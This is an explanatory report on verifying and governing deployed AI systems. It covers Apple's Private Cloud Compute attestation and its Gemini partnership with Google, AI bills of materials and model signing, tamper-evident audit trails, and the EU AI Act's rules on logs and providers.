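PCC also makes it hard to target a specific person. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and each request carries a single-use token showing that it comes from a legitimate device without identifying the user. The phone encrypts the request so that only a few servers can decrypt it. If Apple had 1,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request for ten of them, an attacker who controlled one server could decrypt at most about 1% of requests and could not choose which users they came from.

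### How a phone checks a server

In *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, a 2025 talk, Mortensen asked whether a private AI service makes a promise about data or is technically limited in what it can do with that data. PCC enforces its limits in software, so the phone needs evidence of which software a server is running. It gets that evidence in four steps.

1. Apple computes a measurement of each software release, which is a hash of the kind described earlier, and adds it to a public log. Apple can add entries but cannot remove or alter one without detection.
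2. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software it loads and signs a statement of the result. This is the attestation. The keys that can decrypt users' requests stay inside the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on Apple's chips, and software cannot copy them out.
3. The phone receives attestations from a small group of servers. It checks that each comes from a certified PCC server and looks for the measurement in the public log.
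4. The phone encrypts the request with a new key, then encrypts that key so that only the servers that passed the check can recover it.

Suppose a user asks Siri to find a letter from her oncologist and draft a reply. The current release of the server software has the measurement 7c1e (real ones are much longer). An Apple employee has secretly prepared a version that works the same way but saves a copy of every prompt, and has gotten it approved to run on one server. Changing even one line of the software changes its measurement, so this version has a different one, say b942. The server's hardware signs a statement containing b942. The phone does not find b942 in the log, so it does not encrypt the request's key for that server. Even if the encrypted request reached that server, the server could not read it.

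To make the server report 7c1e instead, the employee would have to defeat the hardware that takes the measurement. It would be easier to add b942 to the log. Phones would then accept the altered server, but the entry would stay in public view, which makes the attack risky for Apple. Apple has promised to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first. A malicious release could therefore run for weeks before any outsider could examine it.

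The user also depends on Apple for the program on her phone that does the checking. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the company has published source code for that program, so researchers can at least see how the check should work.

### The agreement with Google

On 12 January 2026, Google and Apple announced a "multi-year collaboration" in a joint statement (Google, 2026). Apple would base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology, while Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and PCC. ChannelLife noted that the companies did not disclose the deal's financial terms, commercial arrangements or governance.

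Press reports give some of the deal's terms. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites Bloomberg for the price, $1 billion a year, and the Financial Times for the form of the deal, a cloud computing contract rather than a licence. In March, The Information reported that Apple had "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centres and could use it to produce smaller models through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. The report relied on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the arrangement.

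In June Apple introduced five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". They share what Apple calls a common initial foundation, which it then developed separately for each use. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, wrote that the new Siri runs on a custom Gemini model, but MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* describes the server models as Apple's own, refined with data from Google's frontier models. In its June account, Apple did not specify whether the shared foundation was a set of Gemini weights or a new model trained with Google's methods.

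| | Two models on the device | Two models on Apple's servers | AFM 3 Cloud Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Dictation, voices | Everyday server requests, images | Complex reasoning, tasks that use several tools |
| Where the weights run | User's device | Apple's data centres | Google's data centres |
| Chips | Apple | Apple | NVIDIA, Intel and Google |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple | Apple |
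| Stored log of prompts and answers at the host | Not applicable | None, by design | None, by design |

Google therefore has no part in answering most requests. According to *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, and other executives told reporters that Siri does not use the Gemini app, Google Assistant, Google Search or the systems that run models for Google's own customers.

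Requests to AFM 3 Cloud Pro reach machines in Google's buildings. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google supplies the servers, a security chip called Titan, and the confidential computing that shields data during processing. Apple and Google also jointly wrote the open-source host software that runs underneath Apple's own programs. If all this works, Google sees only encrypted traffic, though it could presumably still measure how much arrives and when.

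Apple decides which software may handle requests. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published by Apple, says that Apple devices trust only PCC software that Apple has approved, even in buildings Apple doesn't own. Google could stop supplying machines, but it could not swap in its own inference software and still receive readable requests from iPhones.

Google has more influence over the next generation of models. Olson (2026) warned in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* that Apple risks depending too much on a competitor. The Pentagon depended on Anthropic for the next version of Claude in much the same way. Apple may be better placed if it can keep training smaller models from Gemini, but how long it can do so depends on a contract outsiders have not seen.

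The January and June announcements also leave unclear who has copies of the weights. Apple did much of the early training on Google's cloud TPUs, so the weights were presumably on Google's machines at that stage. The announcements don't specify whether Google kept a copy, whether Apple could keep using its models if the agreement ended, or how soon Apple receives each new version of Gemini.

### More companies to trust

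On its own servers, Apple designs both the chip that signs the attestation and the software that the chip measures. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) pointed out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what the signatures prove to a user. Apple photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over server setup. These checks would make it difficult for a supplier or a few employees to tamper with a machine, but they offer less protection if Apple itself misuses its keys.

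The servers in Google's data centres rely on security features from Intel, NVIDIA and Google in place of Apple's Secure Enclave. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) observes that this adds independent sources of evidence but also means users must trust more companies, chips and low-level software.

For any component that could leak users' data if compromised, Apple requires attestation to rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Someone who stole one vendor's attestation keys could forge statements from its chips, but those statements would not be enough. The protection is weaker against Google, which makes the Titan chip and also controls physical access to the machines. Where Titan is one of the two sources, protection from Google depends on the other one. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system, which makes it harder to add one unnoticed.

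The history of confidential computing hardware does not justify NVIDIA's assurance to users that, with its technology, nobody can look at their data, "not even the system's builders". Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog whose author supports confidential computing, describes a list of vulnerabilities that grows every year. Apple seems somewhat cautious about the hardware too, since it does not rely on it alone and applies its publication rules to everything from the firmware to the applications.

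Apple also phased in the protections it promised for Google's machines. In June it said it would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview, so people who tried the new features early had only some of them. The announcement did not list which were missing.

### What outside researchers found

A public log is useful only if someone examines the software. In October 2024 Apple released a Virtual Research Environment, which runs a nearly unmodified copy of the PCC software on a Mac. Apple also published source code for some key components and offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

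Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of the security company Sentry, used these tools. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the program that sets up a PCC server when it starts. An attacker who controlled the server's configuration could write files with full system privileges and redirect telemetry, the operational data a server sends out, to a machine of their choice. Apple paid Selmanaj $150,000 (Amir, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, 2026).

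An ordinary user could not have supplied that configuration, so the danger came mainly from an insider or someone who had already broken into Apple's systems. But a phone comparing the server's software with the log would have found a match, because the flaw was in software that Apple had published and listed. Publication did let Selmanaj see in Apple's source code that a function meant to validate part of the configuration was empty.

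*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) examined the tokens that let a phone use PCC anonymously. A phone receives a longer-lived token and derives single-use tokens from it. The researchers found that anyone with both kinds of token and a secret value called a salt could tell which requests came from the same device. Apple reduces this risk by giving all three only to the server that processes the request. The researchers also tested Apple's checks by altering tokens and swapping them between two Macs. In these tests, the check that a single-use token came from the longer-lived one did not work as Apple's documentation described.

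Both findings concern differences between what Apple designed and what it built, and neither shows that anyone read users' requests. Users of an ordinary cloud service would have had little chance of discovering such differences.

flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* makes a harsher criticism. It argues that because Apple offers no reproducible build, outsiders cannot confirm that the published source code is what the servers run. With a reproducible build, anyone could compile the source and get exactly the same program, with the same measurement. This is a real gap, but a narrower one than the criticism suggests. Apple also publishes the compiled programs, and the phone checks their measurements. Researchers can study those programs directly, although compiled code is much slower to read and a hidden function is easier to miss.

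### What an attestation leaves out

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* distinguishes between proving a program's identity and proving that it follows a policy. Attestation proves only the program's identity. If Apple published a release that saved every prompt, its servers would pass the phone's check until someone read the program and objected.

A correct attestation reveals even less about the model's answers. Suppose the user with the letter from her oncologist asks what her test result means, and the model confuses two units of measurement. The server may run exactly the listed software, delete the request on time and still give her a frightening wrong answer. Apple's 2024 research tools let people run "demonstration models", which help test the software but are a poor guide to how the models behind Siri behave.

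Some parts of a server can also change without a new software release. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded the contents page of a revised PCC security guide, which lists a chapter on settings and files that Apple can use to manage a server's behaviour while it is running. An auditor would therefore need to know which release was running and which settings were active. Grok's published prompt was similarly incomplete in July 2025.

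The revised guide also describes an agent that keeps "bounded cross-request state" over a connection. An assistant that carries out a task in several steps has to remember the earlier ones, so "no data after a request" no longer quite describes that feature. Keeping a conversation in memory until it ends is still very different from storing it for 30 days. How well the feature protects privacy depends largely on where Apple sets the limit and whether the published software enforces it.

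### Investigating an incident without logs

If the oncology patient complained about her wrong answer, Apple would have no copy to examine. It could ask her for a screenshot and send the same question to the same model. But the phone may have added parts of her medical letter to the original request, and the model's answers vary between attempts, so Apple might get a correct answer and never learn what went wrong. To reproduce the request more closely, Apple might need the letter, and the patient would have to decide whether to share it.

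Faults that affect a small share of requests would be even harder to find. Anthropic took weeks in 2025 to find errors in the software serving Claude, even though it stored conversations that users could agree to share. Apple's permitted metrics would probably show that a server was crashing or unusually slow, but they would show a fault such as stray Thai characters in English answers only if Apple was already counting them. Apple could add a counter in a later release, but it couldn't go back to find out when the fault began or whom it had affected.

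Security investigators would also lose evidence when a server restarts, because the random disk key that protects users would destroy anything an intruder had left on the disk. Apple would still have the public software log, the hardware records and any metrics that had left the server. It could use these to establish which release was running at the time, but not to reconstruct the requests the server had handled.

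Without logs, Apple also can't do the kind of monitoring for which Anthropic requires 30 days of storage. Apple could check each request as it arrives, but it designed PCC so that it cannot connect one request with others from the same person. This seems a reasonable choice for an assistant that mostly handles people's messages, photos and appointments, since the risk of someone stealing stored conversations would be much greater than the danger from an occasional harmful request. The balance between these risks would change if Apple offered a model as capable as Claude Mythos 5 through PCC.

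Apple benefits from not storing prompts because it has no old ones for a court to demand. If a court ordered Apple to start saving them, the company would have to install new server software, and phones would not send prompts to servers running that software until its measurement appeared in the public log.

### Similar systems from other companies

Other companies use the same techniques. The messaging service Signal uses Intel's secure hardware so that its own servers cannot see who is contacting whom, according to Unmitigated Risk. Google Cloud plans to make confidential computing available across its services, so smaller companies could use the hardware without designing their own.

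The closest equivalent to PCC is Google's Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's chips for Google's own users. For the first release, Google relied on an outside auditor to confirm that the design met strict privacy and security guidelines, and it promised more ways for outsiders to verify the system later. NCC Group (2025) assessed the system's attestation and encryption, among other things. It found several problems, including a weakness in the component that sets up encrypted sessions. It rated the risk from this weakness as low but had not determined whether an attacker could exploit it. Google told the auditors that it had fixed or was working on some of the problems.

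An audit gives users the judgement of specialists who have examined the system, which a log entry does not. But the auditors examined the version they received in 2025, and Google can change its software afterwards. Apple's log covers every release, including any that nobody outside the company has examined.

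## Bills of materials and signatures for AI components

An iPhone sends a request to one of Apple's AI servers only if the server's software appears in a public log. Most organisations that use AI have no such check and rely on documents instead. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components, with their versions and origins. A digital signature shows who issued a file and whether anyone has altered it since.

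Software companies already use bills of materials to find faulty components. Early in 2026, attackers released a tampered version of LiteLLM, a tool that connects applications to AI models, that stole cloud credentials. A company with a current list of its software could have searched for that version in minutes instead of asking every team what it had installed.

These lists can be very long. Cesarano and Monperrus, who describe the LiteLLM attack, put together a reference AI system from 48 open-source projects, with at least one for each job from collecting training data to answering requests. The projects directly require 4,664 packages, and following the whole chain of dependencies leads to 11,508. The system contains about 392 million lines of code. The 48 projects account for 82.6 million of them, and the packages they depend on account for nearly four times as many.

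Companies may not run this exact combination. The researchers used a language model to suggest candidates but kept only projects with documented use in production. For C and C++ projects, their count includes only direct dependencies. It also omits the drivers that let software use a chip, and these drivers can change a model's numerical results.

### What the two main formats cover

Other companies can use a bill of materials only if their software can read it. The two widely used formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both were first made for ordinary software and now have additions for AI.

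SPDX's *AI* describes fields for AI systems and models, and requires a licence for each model. nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists other required fields, including supplier, version, release time and download location. Optional fields cover performance, safety risk and how autonomously the system acts. These fields suit models that people download, but a bank that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock has no download location to enter.

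CycloneDX reserves names for properties of models, prompts and tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OWASP published its first guide to AI bills of materials, CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML BOM*, in March 2026.

The formats also define "hyperparameter" differently. SPDX defines it as a setting fixed before training, such as the learning rate, which excludes the sampling settings of a running model. CycloneDX defines it as a parameter "used to configure a model", which could include them. A program that converts one format to the other might file a sampling temperature among the training settings.

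Governments have started to recommend what a bill of materials for AI should contain. In June 2025, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a general outline, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (BSI, 2025). On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed it with 50 "minimum elements" in seven groups, which cover the bill of materials itself, the system as a whole, and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, the bill of materials should give the producer, version, licence, training methods and a hash of the weights or related files. The agencies describe the elements as "not mandatory".

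In July the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations updated the minimum contents of a bill of materials for all software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds hashes and the author's signature, and calls for a new list with every release. It adds nothing specific to AI. Authors may leave out files that aren't code but may include configuration files that affect security, and a system prompt could count as either.

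| Part | SPDX | CycloneDX | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fields for AI models | Properties for AI models | Name, version, producer, hash and more |
| Inference software | Listed as ordinary software | Listed as ordinary software | Listed under infrastructure |
| System prompt | No AI field | Reserved name for prompt properties | No element |
| Logs | No AI field | No AI property | Only an example of what documentation might mention |
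| Retention policy | No AI field | No AI property | No element |

A company could add its own fields for logs and retention, but its customers' software couldn't interpret them. Bills of materials lack standard fields for this information because security teams developed these lists to find components with known flaws, and a retention policy isn't a component. But a customer who wants to know who could read a conversation needs the retention policy more than the model's licence.

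### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash function always produces the same short fingerprint for the same file, and a completely different one after even a tiny change. For example, the common hash function SHA-256 produces a string starting with 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as an existing one. If a developer publishes the hash of its weights, anyone who downloads them can compute the hash of their copy and compare the two.

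An attacker who can replace the weights on a website may be able to replace the published hash too. A digital signature lets users detect the replacement. The developer signs the file with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the file and the developer's key. Without the private key, an attacker can't produce a valid signature for an altered file.

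### How developers sign weights

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released the first stable version of a tool for signing models. A large model consists of many files, including settings, a tokenizer and pieces of the weights. The tool hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest once. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

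Signing all the components together protects against the replacement of only some of them. If someone swaps only the tokenizer, the weights are intact, but the model receives the wrong tokens and produces nonsense. A check against the signed manifest detects the swap because the tokenizer's hash no longer matches.

The developer can sign with a key it already has or use Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the second option. The training software proves to Sigstore its own identity, or that of the person running it, and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a public log. As with Apple's software log, an employee could still release an unauthorized model in the company's name, but anyone at the company who watched the log would see the entry.

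*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature when someone uploads the model to a site such as Hugging Face, chooses it for an application, or uses it to build another model. All three checks come before the model answers any requests. A machine that reads two gigabytes a second would need nearly seven minutes to hash the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B, so a host could do that whenever it starts a server, but not for every request.

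A valid signature doesn't prove that a model is safe. If attackers controlled the developer's training machines, they could build a hidden fault into the weights, and the developer would sign the weights without knowing. Outsiders can check some ordinary software with a reproducible build, but Cesarano and Monperrus point out that this method doesn't work for training, because two runs of the same procedure produce different weights.

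They suggest using hashes for steps that give the same result every time, such as converting weights to a lower precision. An honest host selling a 4-bit version of an open-weight model could publish its conversion method, and anyone with the original weights could repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Only the training would need another kind of evidence.

### A one-page record for a bank's assistant

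A bill of materials with a few extra lines could answer most questions about who controls a deployed assistant. Suppose the bank from the earlier example moves its assistant to an open-weight model run by an outside host. The bank writes and signs the record below. Real hashes are much longer.

| Item | Entry | Who holds it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Version 2.1, 16-bit, hash 4f9a | Host has a copy; developer has the original | Host, on its own machines |
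| Inference software | Version 3.2, hash 81cc | Host | Host |
| System prompt | Version 27, hash d03e | Bank; host receives it | Bank |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2, top-p 0.99 | Bank | Bank, with each request |
| Host's log | Frankfurt, 30 days | Host | Host |
| Keys to the host's log | New key each day, destroyed after 30 days | Bank | Bank |
| Bank's log | Bank's own data centre, one year | Bank | Bank |
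| Key to the bank's log | One key, replaced every year | Bank | Bank |
| Signing keys | One for the weights, one for this record | Developer; bank | Developer; bank |

The next table changes one thing at a time and compares the running system with the record.

| Change | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|
| The host replaces the weights file with a 4-bit version | The hash of the weights no longer matches |
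| The host loads the correct file, then rounds the weights to 8 bits in memory | Everything matches |
| The host installs a new version of the inference software | The hash of the software no longer matches |
| The host restarts the same software with a lower limit on the length of answers | Everything matches |
| The bank changes one word of its prompt | The hash of the prompt no longer matches |
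| Another program adds a sentence to the prompt on its way to the model | Everything matches, if the hash covers only the bank's own text |
| The bank's app starts sending a temperature of 0.8 | The setting differs, if someone looks at the actual requests |
| The host keeps its log for 90 days | Everything matches |

The record does not show the rounding because the hash describes the file on disk, while the model runs from a copy in memory. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a model often keeps its name after such a conversion, so the name doesn't reveal the change either. Hosts usually choose the precision and the length limit when they start the software. If the record also contained a hash of these settings, it would show an honest host's change in both cases.

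A dishonest host could report the old hashes, because the bank cannot read the host's disks and must rely on what the host sends. Hardware attestation would give the bank better evidence if it measured the settings as well as the program. Without that, the bank would have to compare samples of the host's answers with those of a reference copy.

The record would be more useful for catching honest mistakes. For example, a customer with a list of Microsoft Azure's server software in August 2025 could have seen that Azure was running an old version of vLLM, but would still have needed to know that this version ignored requests for more reasoning.

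A hash mismatch doesn't show how much a change matters. Correcting a comma in the prompt and deleting a rule about fraud would each produce an entirely new hash. The bank therefore needs to keep old versions of its prompt, as well as their hashes, so that someone can compare the wording.

The log's lifetime is the hardest entry to verify, since a host can always make another copy. But if the host encrypts each day's log with that day's key and the bank destroys the key after 30 days, any copies of the encrypted log become unreadable. The bank still has to trust the host not to keep an unencrypted copy.

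The bank's record would be less complete for a closed model such as Claude. Without the weights, the bank can't compute their hash or check one supplied by Anthropic. CISA tells anyone writing a bill of materials to mark a missing hash as unknown, and to make clear whether they lack a piece of information or are withholding it.

### Audit trails of changes and approvals

The one-page record describes the assistant on the day the bank signs it, but investigators usually need to know how it was set up on the earlier day when something went wrong. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The complaint reaches the risk team months later, and the team has to find out which model version was running, which prompt and sampling settings it used, and who had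 approved them. In many organisations this information is spread across configuration files, software logs and emails.

One proposal is to keep all these records in a single audit trail, a log that people can add to but can't secretly change. Software adds an entry whenever someone trains a model, deploys it or alters its settings. People add entries for approvals and for waivers, which let a team skip a normal check under stated conditions. Each entry names the person or program responsible. The trail should also record what the organisation logs and how long it keeps those logs, which neither SPDX nor CycloneDX covers in its AI fields.

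A chain of hashes makes tampering detectable. Suppose the first entry is "Prompt 26 approved by Lee" and its hash is a1. The second entry is "Prompt 26 deployed", and the software computes its hash, b7, from that text and a1. If someone later changes "Lee" to "Khan", the first entry's hash is no longer a1, so recomputing the second entry's hash no longer gives b7. An auditor can recompute the chain and find the first hash that doesn't match.

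Somebody who can rewrite the entire file can still defeat the chain by changing an early entry and recomputing every later hash, or by deleting the latest entries, which leaves a shorter chain with no breaks. Ojewale and colleagues therefore suggest adding signatures or registering the hashes with an outside service. If the bank sent the latest hash to its auditor every night, the auditor's copy would no longer match the log if somebody later rewrote that day's entries.

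The trail can also connect organisations that don't want to share their logs. A host could publish a signed reference to an entry, with the model's version and a hash but no confidential details. The bank would then know, for example, that the host had changed its software on 4 March. An auditor with permission could later ask for the full entry and verify that it was the same one.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that this is practical. It records training runs automatically, stores hashes of requests and answers by default instead of their text, and has a command for entering approvals. They leave to future research how developers and auditors would use such a trail and whether it would change anyone's behaviour.

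An audit trail records the order of events but not their causes. If the bank edited its prompt on the same day that the host updated its software, the trail would include both changes, but someone would still have to test which one caused the bad advice. The trail also contains only what people and programs report to it, so an employee who changed a setting through an unmonitored route would leave no entry. Whoever edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 bypassed xAI's review in a similar way.

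### Dividing the checks among companies

Somebody has to be responsible for examining these records. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, covers 18 areas, from audits to the management of employees' devices. The alliance distinguishes three kinds of provider. A model provider develops, trains and distributes models, an orchestrated service provider connects models to data and tools, and an application provider builds the product that people use. In the earlier Bedrock example, Anthropic would be the model provider and AWS probably the orchestrated service provider. The bank is AWS's customer, but it would also count as an application provider because it builds its own assistant.

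Each company is responsible for audits of its own part. All three should have independent assessors examine their systems at least once a year and after significant changes. A model provider's assessors should focus on training data quality, bias and resistance to attacks. Every provider should also keep evidence linking model versions and training data to deployed systems.

That last duty is difficult when another company runs the system. Anthropic can record which version it delivered to AWS, but it can't see Bedrock's logs, and it sees even less on the Pentagon's networks. The guidelines' chapter on audits doesn't resolve this. Much of its advice for model providers repeats the advice for all providers almost word for word.

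Separate audits can also miss a fault in how two companies' parts work together. An annual assessment would probably have missed the 2025 misrouting of Claude requests anyway, because the fault lasted only a few weeks. The guidelines say a significant change should trigger another assessment, but the worst of the misrouting followed a routine change to load balancing.

### Stale lists and the power to act

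Few organisations use bills of materials for AI so far. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for a US think tank, calls practical use "nascent". Several companies sell tools for making the lists, and at least two open-source projects offer such tools. According to the memo, more than one major contractor says it already makes these lists, possibly because it expects the government to require them.

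Signing has made more visible progress. NVIDIA signs each version of its models in the OpenSSF format, and HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the signing project, reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is adopting it. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study of Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, which found that information about models' origins was often incomplete and rarely signed.

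Critics of these lists usually object that they go out of date. A company can edit a prompt or update a database without releasing any software, so nothing triggers a new list. Cloud services change so often that, according to CISA, sending a list for every change could overwhelm suppliers and customers. AI agents add to the problem because they can connect to new tools while they work. Friedman and Leiserson accept that a list cannot fully capture a system's state or behaviour at a particular moment.

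Automation could solve much of this. A host's software could produce a new list at every update and let customers fetch the current one. Cesarano and Monperrus would go further and label every answer with the versions of the weights, prompt, filters and sampling settings that produced it. If answers got worse, engineers could see which of these had changed. The two researchers say no mainstream serving software does this yet.

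Even a fully up-to-date bill of materials would not let a customer undo a supplier's change. In August 2025, GPT-4o's users knew exactly which model they wanted restored but had no control over it. Software developers avoid this problem with a lockfile, which names the exact version of every component so that anyone can rebuild the same system later. Cesarano and Monperrus want an equivalent for AI, but a lockfile works only if the old version remains available, and the developer of a closed model can withdraw it.

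A contract can give the customer some control that the list does not. The bank could require its host to give 30 days' notice before changing any item in the record, and to refund the bank's fees if a hash changes without notice. It could also ask a developer to keep a named version available for two years. The customer can then use the list as evidence of whether the supplier kept its promise. Large customers are more likely to get such terms than small ones, unless regulators or big buyers make them standard.

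Friedman and Leiserson think governments and other large buyers should start by requiring suppliers to know what their products contain and answer questions about them, which is simpler than requiring a complete list. They give two precedents. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of the outside components in their custom software. A US law passed for the 2023 fiscal year requires government contractors to certify that they don't use hardware from three Chinese companies.

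This approach leaves the information with the supplier, so the customer has to trust the answers. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge this risk but say that contract law and penalties for false claims give suppliers a reason to be honest. They also worry that requiring full lists too early would lead every buyer to demand a different one. They don't think the G7's elements can serve as the common standard yet, partly because some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently.

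Many entries will stay blank for the most popular models, because their developers treat their training data sources as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson would keep those entries in the list and mark them as unknown. Marking the gaps can help a bank choose between two hosts. If one gives the hash of its inference software and the other writes "withheld", the bank learns before choosing that it wouldn't be able to check the second host's software for changes.

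## What the EU AI Act requires of providers and deployers

Writing a bill of materials for an AI system is mostly voluntary, but EU law will soon require some companies to keep logs and documents. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, works like product safety law, with heavier duties for riskier systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed parts of the Act and postponed the heaviest duties. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

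### Who has duties, and from when

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. One organisation can be both, as the bank that built its own assistant on Claude would be for that assistant. Anthropic would be the provider of the model. AWS, which only runs the model, doesn't clearly fit either definition.

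Some AI systems are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products. Others are high-risk because of the area they are used in. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* lists these areas, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and the courts. An assistant that explains why a card was declined would probably not be high-risk, but a system that decides who gets a loan would be.

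| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

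The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the start date for the transparency duties did not change.

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exception is a system intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the duties start and then change as little as possible. Avoiding changes would be difficult for a tool built on a hosted model, because developers withdraw old models and switching to a replacement could well count as a significant change.

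The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could use a model the way the Pentagon uses Claude without keeping any of the logs the Act requires.

### Logs "under their control"

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must include, among other things, the times of each use, the database searched and the people who checked the result. The Act sets no minimum contents for other high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether a hiring tool's log must include the prompt, the model version or the sampling settings.

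Providers have a separate duty to keep the logs under Article 19, as do deployers under Article 26, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Each must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks must keep them with the records that financial services law already requires.

The Act doesn't define control. On the narrowest reading, a company controls only the logs on its own machines. A broader reading would include logs it has a contractual right to obtain. Even possessing logs may not establish control. In the New York Times case, which falls under US law, OpenAI argued that it did not control its business customers' logs.

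The phrase also limits what regulators can obtain. Under Article 21, a national authority can demand a provider's logs if it gives reasons, but only those under the provider's control. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest developers, order companies to retain data and documents. Like the court order against OpenAI, such an order could interrupt normal deletion. This power mainly concerns systems whose provider also developed the model, such as ChatGPT, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines.

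Article 12 itself contains no exception for logs outside a company's control. A provider whose system cannot record the relevant events breaches the article, no matter who would have stored the records. That exception may excuse a company from keeping logs, but the provider must still build a system that can produce them.

A provider must keep its technical documentation available to authorities for ten years, much longer than logs must be kept. An investigator looking into a bad decision seven months later could still read how the company designed the system but might find no record of what the system did.

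### How duties pass between companies

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system it did not develop if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer that writes a system prompt instructing a general chat assistant to rank job applicants has probably done this. It would then need technical documentation, a risk management system and a formal assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements.

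A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Correcting punctuation in a prompt would not normally count, but replacing the model might, unless the provider had included that change in its assessment.

It is harder to tell what the Act requires of hosts. If a host reduces a model's weights to 4-bit precision, a hiring tool built on the model might become less accurate than its provider has declared. Article 25 applies to any "third-party", so its wording might make the host the tool's provider, even if the host doesn't know the tool exists. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and supply-chain duties, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a warning that one provider's decision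 about whether a system is high-risk can affect companies that later modify or rebrand it.

When a new company becomes the provider, the original one loses that role for the system but must help its successor. The Omnibus specifies that it must supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The company behind a general chat assistant could therefore avoid the duty with one sentence in its terms.

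The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool, service or component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

The Omnibus made breaches of these duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The new fines apply to "providers and operators". A company that only runs another company's model may be neither, so it is unclear whether it would risk a fine by refusing to sign an agreement.

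Developers of general-purpose models must already inform companies that build on them. Under Article 53, the information must let those companies understand the model's capabilities and limits and meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the developer's acceptable use policy;
- the release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters;
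- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
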